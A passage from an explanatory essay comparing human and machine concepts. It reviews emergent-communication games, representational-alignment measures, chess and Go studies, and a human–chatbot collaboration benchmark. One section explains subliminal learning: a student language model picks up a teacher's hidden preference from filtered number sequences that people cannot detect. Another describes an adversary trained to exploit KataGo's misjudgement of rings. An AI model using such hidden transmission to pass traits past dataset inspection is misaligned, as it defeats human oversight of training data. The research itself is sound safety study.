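| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The networks did nearly as well with noise as with pictures of objects such as beavers and bayonets. When Bouchacourt and Baroni kept the same two noise inputs but switched which one was the target, the Sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. This suggests that a symbol expressed a comparison, roughly "the one with more of this", and didn't name a kind of object.

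Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared how the networks represented the pictures. They calculated the similarity between every pair of pictures, both in each network's representations and in the original lists of numbers, and measured how well these sets of similarities agreed. In successful runs of the easier game, the correlation between Sender and Receiver was 0.98, but each network's correlation with the original lists was only 0.33. In runs where the networks failed to communicate, they agreed less with each other and more with the original lists. One successful Sender represented two similar-looking avocados very differently (their similarity fell from 0.82 to −0.27) and a cabin in a field and a telephone almost identically (their similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94).

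The Sender and Receiver succeeded together, and in each round the symbol referred to the same picture for both. An observer who saw only their scores on pictures could easily have concluded that they also shared people's concepts of animals and furniture. Bouchacourt and Baroni go further and say that the networks had extracted no information about kinds of object. That seems too strong for the harder game, in which the networks saw different pictures and still scored 83%, so the symbols must have carried something that different beavers have in common, even if it was only a typical colour or texture.

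*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that when a fixed, pretrained network supplies the visual input, an experiment can show how signals relate to that input, but not how communication and vision shape each other. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), the agents learned to process images while they played. They reached about 93% accuracy, but their signals were unstable and tied to the particular game. When the experimenters gave the two agents different viewpoints, which made an object's absolute position less useful for identifying it, the agents settled on eight messages, mostly about colour. The design of a task can push machines towards distinctions that people also draw, but success at the task doesn't guarantee that machines will draw them.

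### A preference hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the best-known recent experiment of this kind in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. A language model, the teacher, has a trait such as a preference for owls, and a student model acquires the trait by training on text from the teacher that has nothing to do with owls. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

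*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the procedure, which it applies to three freely available models:

1. The experimenters make a teacher by instructing a model to love owls and think about them all the time.
2. They have the teacher continue sequences of numbers (or, in another version, chess games).
3. They discard any output that refers to the trait, even subtly.
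4. They train a student, which starts as a copy of the same original model, on the remaining output.

A second student, the control, gets the same training, but on numbers from a model that received no instruction about owls. The control is needed because training on any long list of numbers might change a model's answers. Subliminal learning has occurred if the first student becomes more likely to name owls as its favourite animal and the control does not.

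A trait normally passes from teacher to student only if both started as copies of the same model. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass a trait between different models failed. A plausible reason is that copies of one model store information in the same way, so adjusting the student's weights to imitate the teacher's numbers also makes its other answers more like the teacher's. Researchers have proposed more specific explanations. One is that the word "owl" and certain numbers are linked inside the model, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Later work passed traits between models of different designs, but it used ordinary sentences instead of numbers.

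Later experiments have reproduced the effect and shown more about which traits transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour could raise a student's preference for others, with the colours forming clear clusters. Students tended to pick up a group of similar traits together early in training, and the effects became more distinct later. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) connected a student to an image generator. The generator produced the student's favourite animal more often than it did when connected to the original model, but preferences for a colour or style did not carry over.

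The effect may be quite fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common training shortcut in which developers leave a model's original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. The transfer was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when the experimenters trained all the original weights instead. A student trained with a standard opening instruction also didn't show the preference when the experimenters left that instruction out. If these results hold generally, subliminal learning is an unreliable way for models to influence each other, but it still shows that people can inspect every number in a training set and miss something that affects the student.

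The teacher's numbers carry information about its preference for owls, but nothing selected them for that purpose. By Mollo and Millière's standard they are more like tree rings than words, so it would be misleading to call them a secret message. People have the concept of an owl and lack only a way to detect the preference in the numbers. Amjith and colleagues could identify the trait of nearly every student from its weights, including traits that never appeared in the generated images.

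### The ring that Go programs misjudge

In the examples so far, machines picked up something that people missed, but in Go, researchers found a case where people could see the machine's mistake. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it, so both sides must constantly judge which groups are safe. KataGo, which chose the same move as AlphaGo when it analysed move 37, plays far better than any human and ordinarily judges groups extremely well.

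In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up that copy's response to any position. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which exploited a detail of the scoring rules. After Wang and colleagues blocked this method, the adversary learned a better one. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

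The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above human level. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs, who saw the threat to the ring and avoided it.

One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have beaten several other leading programs the same way. This is a clear case of shared rationale, because a person took the reason behind a machine's success and applied it to new opponents.

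KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that repair and two of their own. Each repaired program did much better against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries and let the defending program examine 65,536 positions per move.

| Repair | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
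| Starting some practice games from positions with rings (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer adversaries | 42% |
| Replacing the network with one of a different design, a vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries won with variations on the ring. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual kind of network judges safety from nearby stones and so fails on large shapes. The third repair tested this idea with a different kind of network, but that network failed too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots. In late 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed KataGo's exploitability among the known flaws of superhuman programs. It also mentions ELF OpenGo, which often mishandled ladders, a pattern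 that beginners learn.

Before 2022, anyone who compared KataGo's judgements with those of strong players would have had excellent reason to say that the program and the players shared the concept of a safe group. People had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the fault. As with plus and quus, the two ways of judging gave the same answers in the cases compared, but here they also gave different answers in real games. Under the rules of Go, the players were also right, because the ring is captured and removed from the board.

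KataGo might have the same concept as people but make mistakes in applying it, as Davidson's friend would if he misjudged a boat at a distance. KataGo judges the decisive positions better when it searches further ahead, which is some evidence for this view. But such a mistake should disappear once someone has pointed it out. The repaired programs could handle the rings they were trained on, yet they misjudged rings with a slightly different size, position or interior, which a person would find about equally easy. This looks more like a different way of sorting groups than like occasional mistakes.

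The comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo. The adversary used up to 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo to find the fault. People may well have similar faults, but nobody can look for them by playing millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion. Still, once someone explains the ring to a novice, the novice can defend against it and its variations without thousands more examples.

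## Measurements comparing human and machine concepts

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's trouble with rings by training an opponent to look for its weaknesses. Researchers measure the overlap between human and machine concepts more generally by comparing which things each treats as alike. These comparisons are mainly evidence about whether concepts are shared, because people and machines that sort things the same way should also treat the same things as similar.

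### Comparing similarities

Researchers can compare people and networks by measuring how similarly each represents any two objects. They can't match a person's thoughts with a network's activations number by number, and even two networks may have different numbers of activations. To measure similarity for a network, they often multiply the two objects' activations number by number and add up the results. For people, they collect judgements of how similar the objects are. A table of the similarities between every pair of objects is called a similarity matrix.

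Here is a made-up example with four objects, in which the network is influenced by lizards and cucumbers both being green and bumpy.

| Pair | Similarity for a person | Similarity for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Cucumber and banana | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Dog and lizard | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Lizard and cucumber | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Lizard and banana | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dog and banana | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dog and cucumber | 0.0 | 0.1 |

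One way to compare human and machine concepts is to rank the pairs from most to least similar for each. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

Another is to compare nearest neighbours. If *N*ₖ(*i*) is the set of the *k* objects most similar to object *i*, the score for that object is the share of neighbours that the two parties, A and B, have in common:

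$$s_i=\frac{|N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)|}{k}$$

With *k* = 1, the person and the network agree about the dog (nearest to the lizard) and the banana (nearest to the cucumber). They disagree about the other two objects, so the average score is 0.5.

In the odd-one-out task, each party gets three objects and leaves out the one that isn't in the most similar pair. The person leaves out the cucumber from the trio of the dog, the lizard and the cucumber, while the network leaves out the dog. They agree on two of the four possible trios, or 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. So a correlation can look impressive even when the two disagree on half of the choices.

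### The claim that networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should form a similar picture of it.

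Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that could do more tasks represented images more alike. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and measured how far each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. Language models that predicted text better also agreed better with the vision models. But the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

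They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. The third reason resembles Minsky's argument about sparse ideas. The theorem on natural latents also gives some reason to expect different minds to find the same concepts.

Huh and colleagues also proved convergence in an idealised world for networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together. Training leads such a network to represent the similarity of *a* and *b*, apart from a constant, as

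$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose red and orange each appear in 10% of observations. If they were unrelated, they would appear together 1% of the time. If they actually appear together 2% of the time, their similarity is log 2, or about 0.69. A network trained on text about colours and one trained on images of them would arrive at the same figure, provided that words and images both record every event without losing information.

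Real words and images each lose some information. Huh and colleagues mention the sight of a total solar eclipse, which is hard to put into words, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to put into a picture. They also limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks, because a system built for one purpose may do better with a shortcut. Their argument therefore gives little reason to expect a Go program to share our concepts.

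### What remains after correcting the scores

Similarity scores can be high for networks that have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes. Longer lists of activations produce more chance similarity on many measures. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 30 layers each, that means 900 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance. Larger networks usually have longer lists and more layers, so they could appear to converge when they don't.

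To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recomputing the score each time. They set a threshold τ that about 95% of the shuffled scores did not exceed. They then rescaled each real score *s* to (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if it was below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

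Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On linear CKA, a common measure that compares similarity matrices as a whole, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When agreement was measured by nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart things are, and named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

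Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement about neighbours extends to fine detail. Both earlier studies used 1,024 pictures, so the ten nearest neighbours were the nearest 1%, and two networks could share a neighbour because the collection contained nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the car's caption with one about the same make of car.

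When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score between vision and language models for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score between vision and language models for the nearest 1% held steady, so they agreed about broad categories. More detailed captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing information explains only part of the disagreement and that the models also organise the details differently.

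Agreement between models is also weak evidence of what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a better account of what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a shared representation. Quine's "gavagai" problem arises here too.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) goes beyond correlation by testing whether one model can use another's representations. For each word, the researchers find the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation roughly maps one model's directions onto another's, including those for words not used to fit the rotation. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's activations for one region of an image, the second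 model changed its answer about which object was there. This is good evidence that the two models share something they both use, though the test covers only distinctions people already have a word or label for.

Two machines can also converge on a distinction that people cannot interpret. Image classifiers, for example, already share some of the patterns that adversarial examples exploit and that people can't see. Pierucci and colleagues treat whether models agree with each other and whether people can understand them as separate questions. If every future model used some unfamiliar distinction, that would suggest the distinction was useful, but it wouldn't help anyone understand it.

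When image and text models develop similar representations, those representations are often similar to people's too. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in differently built vision networks and found that many of the networks shared some of them, including some related to an image's meaning. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models converge on subtle distinctions that fit human judgements.

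### Odd-one-out choices by people and networks

The largest direct comparisons with people use THINGS, a public collection in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared these choices with those of VGG-16, an older image classifier. They calculated its choices for 20 million trios of pictures from its activations on 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

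The correlation between the human and machine similarity matrices was 0.55. To explain this correlation, Mahner and colleagues looked for a small set of properties that would predict people's choices and another that would predict the network's. They needed 68 properties for people and 70 for the network. Raters who didn't know whether a property came from people or the network judged that the human ones mostly concerned what a thing is, such as an animal or food. More of the network's properties concerned how a thing looks, or mixed the two.

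Even properties that seemed to match could differ. The network had one that looked like "animal", but it was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for some pictures of cages and mesh. Perhaps the network had learned to associate animals with things that often surround them. In a sizable share of trios, people and the network made the same choice based on different properties, so comparing only their choices would have overestimated how much they shared.

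The four other networks Mahner and colleagues examined also relied more on appearance than people did. The difference was smaller for CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, so the gap between people and more recent systems is probably smaller than the one measured for VGG-16.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to reduce the gap through training. They adjusted one model's representations to fit the THINGS choices, used it to label ten million trios of new pictures, and trained other vision models on those labels. They then tested the models on three kinds of new human choices. The ranges below cover the different models, and guessing would score 33%.

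| Kind of trio | Models before training | Models after training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, the models did worst on relations between broad categories. For instance, one classifier put lizards close to some plants and fruits, but after the training it put them closer to other animals. The trained models could score higher than people because the correct answer was whatever most people chose, and any one person is sometimes in the minority. The models also became less certain about the trios that took people longer to decide.

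Training on human groupings improved the models' accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to learn new categories from a single example of each. That fits Quine's suggestion that our sense of similarity follows regularities in nature. But the training moves the machine's concepts towards ours, so it doesn't help people learn a useful distinction that only the machine makes. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that human judgements contain errors and contradictions that a machine need not copy.

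High average agreement can also hide an odd judgement about a rare case. The 1,854 objects in THINGS form about 1.06 billion trios, and each pair of objects appears in only 1,852 of them. Suppose a network agreed with people about everything except that it treated lizards and cucumbers as nearly identical. A random sample of 4.7 million trios would contain about eight with both objects, so the mistake would barely change the score. Researchers would have to test for such mistakes deliberately.

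### Chess concepts from layer to layer

Researchers can also look for human concepts inside a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six concepts from chess teaching in a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. One was the knight outpost, a knight deep in the opponent's position that pawns hold firmly in place. For each concept, they trained probes on the activations at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers to tell positions that illustrate the concept from positions that don't. The most successful probe adapted a technique that other researchers had used to find concepts in AlphaZero that grandmasters could learn.

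The human concepts became harder to find in deeper layers. The probe was typically right about 80–85% of the time in the early layers, but by layer 15 its accuracy for most concepts was between 50% and 65% (guessing would give 50%).

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Strong players chose 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe after training on standard chess.

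| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 75% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 85% | 76% |
| Knight outposts | 84% | 72% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83% | 77% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78% | 71% |
| Control of the centre | 77% | 73% |

Lomasov and colleagues summarise the loss as 10–20%, but it was between about 1 and 12 percentage points across their three kinds of probe. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. The network's own play partly supports this conclusion, since it drops towards amateur level in Chess960. But the probes were also trained only on standard positions, which may explain some of the loss.

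The title of one of their sections, "The Alien Mind Emerges", overstates the results from the deeper layers. A probe can succeed in an early layer because the activations still record where the pieces stand, whether or not the network uses the idea of an outpost. It can fail in a later layer because the network encodes the idea in a form that a simple probe misses, or because the layers near the output keep only the information needed to choose a move. The study also covers only one network. Lomasov and colleagues compare their result with *From Tokens to Thoughts*, a 2025 paper by Chen Shani and others, which they cite as showing that people and language models compress information differently even when their outputs are similar.

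A probe also finds only concepts that researchers chose in advance, a limitation that Pierucci and colleagues see in most methods for studying networks. Lomasov and colleagues used a probe for knight outposts to measure how far that concept had faded by layer 15, but they couldn't find out what distinction, if any, the network used there instead.

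## Experiments in which people learn from or work with a machine

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They then tried to teach these concepts to four of the world's best players.

### Finding a chess idea without naming it

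AlphaZero has a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search program that plays out many possible continuations. The search therefore records the line of play that AlphaZero rated highest and others that it explored but rated lower.

Schut and colleagues assumed that when AlphaZero clearly prefers one line, some concept lies behind the preference. They also assumed that the network encodes the concept as a direction in its activations, like the "refusal direction" in language models. So they looked for a concept vector, a list with one number for each activation in a layer. Multiplying the vector by the activations number by number and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The preferred line should score at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

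$$\min\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected lines, and *T* is the length of the line. The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ adds up the sizes of the numbers in the vector. Keeping it small leaves most of them at zero, so the concept involves few activations. (The inequality is useful only if the preferred line scores strictly higher, since a vector of zeros would satisfy it as written.)

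Suppose there are only three activations, which are 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3, so it fits the requirement that the preferred line score higher. Many other vectors would also fit this one comparison, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branched off at later moves. If a plan was meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Problems of this kind are convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution.

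This method's advantage over a probe is that it can find a concept without anyone naming it first. But a vector may represent something every club player knows, or a quirk of a single position.

### Keeping what was teachable and new

To avoid familiar ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each vector, they then collected more positions in which AlphaZero's plan satisfied the same inequalities, and used these as examples of the concept.

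They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, from a point in training when it chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than a fifth of the example positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The student trained on some of the examples and was tested on the rest, where it improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It also improved more on random positions, so the examples must have taught some general chess skill along with the particular concept.

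The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues extracted one set of basic patterns from the network's activations on grandmasters' games and another from its activations on AlphaZero's own games. They measured how well each set could reconstruct the concept vector:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2$$

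Each *u* is one of the basic patterns, and β and γ are the best weights for combining them. The result is positive if *k* patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector more accurately than *k* patterns from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the result was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had met the requirement for teaching. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 met that requirement, and 17 or 18 of those were also novel.

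"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. The filter compares games, so it could pass an idea that grandmasters know about but avoid playing.

### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had held a world championship title. Each had to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or why AlphaZero's moves were good. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

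| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The paper gives the last gain as 6%, but going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a gain of about 9 percentage points. Together, the players went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

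The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give its standard error, a measure of how much it might vary by chance, as 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average would give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The improvement may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. If the scores for the ten concepts that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time.

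The experiment with grandmasters also had no control group, although the one with student networks did. Four other champions could have served as controls by studying random positions from AlphaZero's games and then taking the same test. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the players learned about the particular concepts and how much they learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. They call the human study "preliminary" in the abstract.

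### A bishop move that makes a queen sacrifice work

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, and after one more move the bishop was on e3 anyway. The main line continues:

| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9. Bg5 h6 | White's bishop goes to g5, and Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6 |
| 10. Be3 O-O | The bishop retreats to e3, and Black castles, which puts the king near that pawn |
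| 11. Nxd4 exd4 | White's knight captures on d4, and a black pawn recaptures |
| 12. Qxd4 Ng4 | White's queen takes the pawn, and a black knight moves aside so that a bishop attacks the queen |
| 13. hxg4 Bxd4 | White takes the knight instead of saving the queen, and Black takes the queen |
| 14. Bxd4 | White's bishop takes Black's bishop |

White has given up a queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. According to AlphaZero's analysis, White is nevertheless better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. White therefore played the bishop to g5 to provoke the move before settling the bishop on e3.

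A strong player can follow this explanation and look for similar chances in other games, so people can share the rationale for this move. The explanation uses only familiar ideas, such as a weakened king and the value of the pieces. This is unsurprising, since McGrath and colleagues had found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many human chess concepts could be read from the program's network, even though it had been trained without human games.

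It is harder to say what this move has in common with other examples of the same concept. In another puzzle for that concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2, then five moves later sacrifices the b-pawn, which helps to shelter its own king. The grandmaster could explain part of the plan, noting that the queen stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and is well placed if the b-pawn advances, but called it "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that both puzzles involve improving the pieces and preparing an unusual long-term sacrifice, but they admit that the exact connection isn't clear. They also fitted a graph that linked the concept to known ones, including control of space and recapturing pieces, but a player could not use those links to decide when to move a bishop to g5.

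### The machine's concept or a useful neighbour

The grandmaster who studied the concept behind these two puzzles improved from zero out of four to two out of four. Across all the concepts, the players still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new puzzles, so they had learned at most part of what it was doing.

The test also used only positions where a concept applied. Someone who has learned what "ketch" means must be able to say that a yawl is not one, and a player who has learned AlphaZero's concept should likewise recognize when a tempting sacrifice is not an example of it. A player who had only become more willing to give up material could score better on these puzzles without learning when the concept doesn't apply. A stronger test would mix the puzzles with similar-looking positions in which the concept's score is low and ask players to tell the two kinds apart.

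The safest conclusion for now is that the grandmasters learned something useful close to AlphaZero's concepts. This is still notable because Schut and colleagues found the ideas in a network's activations without naming them first, and some of the players best placed to recognise old ideas called them new. The result also gives some support to Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that people might acquire a machine's content by taking part in its practice, since the players learned by working through examples rather than from definitions.

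The study provides little evidence about alien concepts in the strict sense. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas just beyond what champions knew and discarded nearly all the candidates. Players would have shown no gain on a concept that none of them could learn, but they could also have shown no gain on a learnable concept because of bad luck with its four puzzles.

### How professional Go changed

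Professional Go players have had years to learn from machines. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game.

They measured the quality of each move with KataGo. For every position, KataGo chose its best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

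To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came on move 10 scores 50. As the database grows, new sequences come later in the game, and the scores should fall.

The quality of professional Go play changed fairly little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo and other superhuman programs appeared. Novelty also rose sharply, although it was expected to drift downward. Shin and colleagues compared the first new move of each game with the other moves. The table shows average quality in percentage points, relative to the other moves played before superhuman programs appeared.

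| | Other moves | First new move |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After superhuman programs | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Before players encountered the programs, their new moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than their other moves. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.1 points, so players had become better at innovating. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't show that the extra novelty caused the better play. All the professionals encountered the programs at about the same time, so there was no group without them for comparison.

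### Whether the players were copying

Professionals could have achieved all this by memorising what programs play. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had also improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. About 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21, so a player could hardly have memorised the right answer, yet these moves improved too.
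- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. Those replies had become better as well.
- They had a program generate 600,000 moves against itself and added these to the record as if they had come before AlphaGo. If players had been copying the program's new sequences, their own would no longer count as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

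Players therefore very probably did more than recite memorised sequences. But these tests can't distinguish a player who understands why a move works from one who has developed a good intuition for the moves that programs play. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could also be its second choice, or the first choice of another program the player had studied.

KataGo's scores are also a slightly flawed measure of skill. Professionals train with programs like KataGo, and a player who picked up its mistakes would score well for making them. KataGo misjudges large rings of stones, for example. Such cases are probably too rare to explain the whole improvement, but they mean that the scores measure agreement with a very strong program as well as skill.

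The evidence from Go shows that people and programs came to agree more about which moves are good, including in new positions. This is evidence that they partly share concepts. To find out whether they also share the reasons behind those moves, researchers would have to ask players to explain their moves, then test the explanations on positions where a player who understands the reason for a move would play differently from one who makes it out of habit.

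### Building a pattern with a chatbot

Chess and Go players can learn from a program that learns nothing about them, but in a conversation both sides can, at least in principle, adjust to each other. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests how well a person and a language model do this, using a puzzle adapted from earlier research on pairs of people.

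One partner, the Helper, could see a target pattern of four tiles. The other, the Worker, had 24 tiles, many of them similar, and couldn't see the target. The Helper had to explain in typed messages which tiles to use and where to put them. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same tiles in different arrangements, so partners could save effort by reusing names they had agreed on earlier.

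Forty people in the UK each worked with the model GPT-4.1, half as Helpers and half as Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message. Poelitz and colleagues compared the results with what psychologists have found when both partners are human.

| What pairs of people tend to do | What people and GPT-4.1 did |
|---|---|
| Make fewer errors when the Helper can see the board | The same |
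| Improve with practice | Showed no significant improvement |
| Say more when the Helper can't see the board | Used about as many words either way |
| Ask and correct more when the Helper can't see the board | Asked and corrected significantly less |
| Settle on short names that both use | Used few names in common, and fewer as time went on |

People soon shortened their descriptions, calling one tile "the checkerboard". The model kept writing phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" long after it was clear which tile it meant. The clearest convention came from the model, which sometimes mentioned the identification numbers its software gave the tiles. People began to use the numbers too, as in "put ID0 on 0,0".

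GPT-4.1 was poor at repairing misunderstandings. When one Worker asked whether a tile was in the right place, the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next tile, instead of asking the Worker to describe what was there. In another game, a person told the model to rotate a tile, then had to repeat the correction for the same tile in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues count this as forgetting a correction, although the model might reasonably have treated the new puzzle as separate. They suspect that people asked fewer questions over time because the answers didn't help.

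The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement with practice. It also didn't test pairs of people using the same typed messages, so some of the differences from earlier research, much of which used speech, may come from typing. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and Poelitz and colleagues stress that other models may behave differently.

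Other researchers have found similar problems, though. Poelitz and colleagues cite analyses from 2024 and 2025 in which Shaikh and others found that language models ask for clarification much less often than people do. Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that collaboration went better after they trained a model to do more of this clarifying. Jones and colleagues concluded in 2026 that language models and people both learn to form conventions, but not with each other. Some of the difficulty comes from people. In a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie, people made less effort to clear up misunderstandings when they thought they were talking to a machine.

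### Agreeing on results and agreeing on reasons

The picture of the board helped because it let the Helper see a mistake without asking about it. It served the same purpose as the sensing test in Goldreich and colleagues' theory. Pairs without the picture had to rely on conversation, which neither partner kept up very well. A shared task can therefore make shared reference much easier to establish, because a wrong tile on the board lets both partners discover that they have misunderstood each other.

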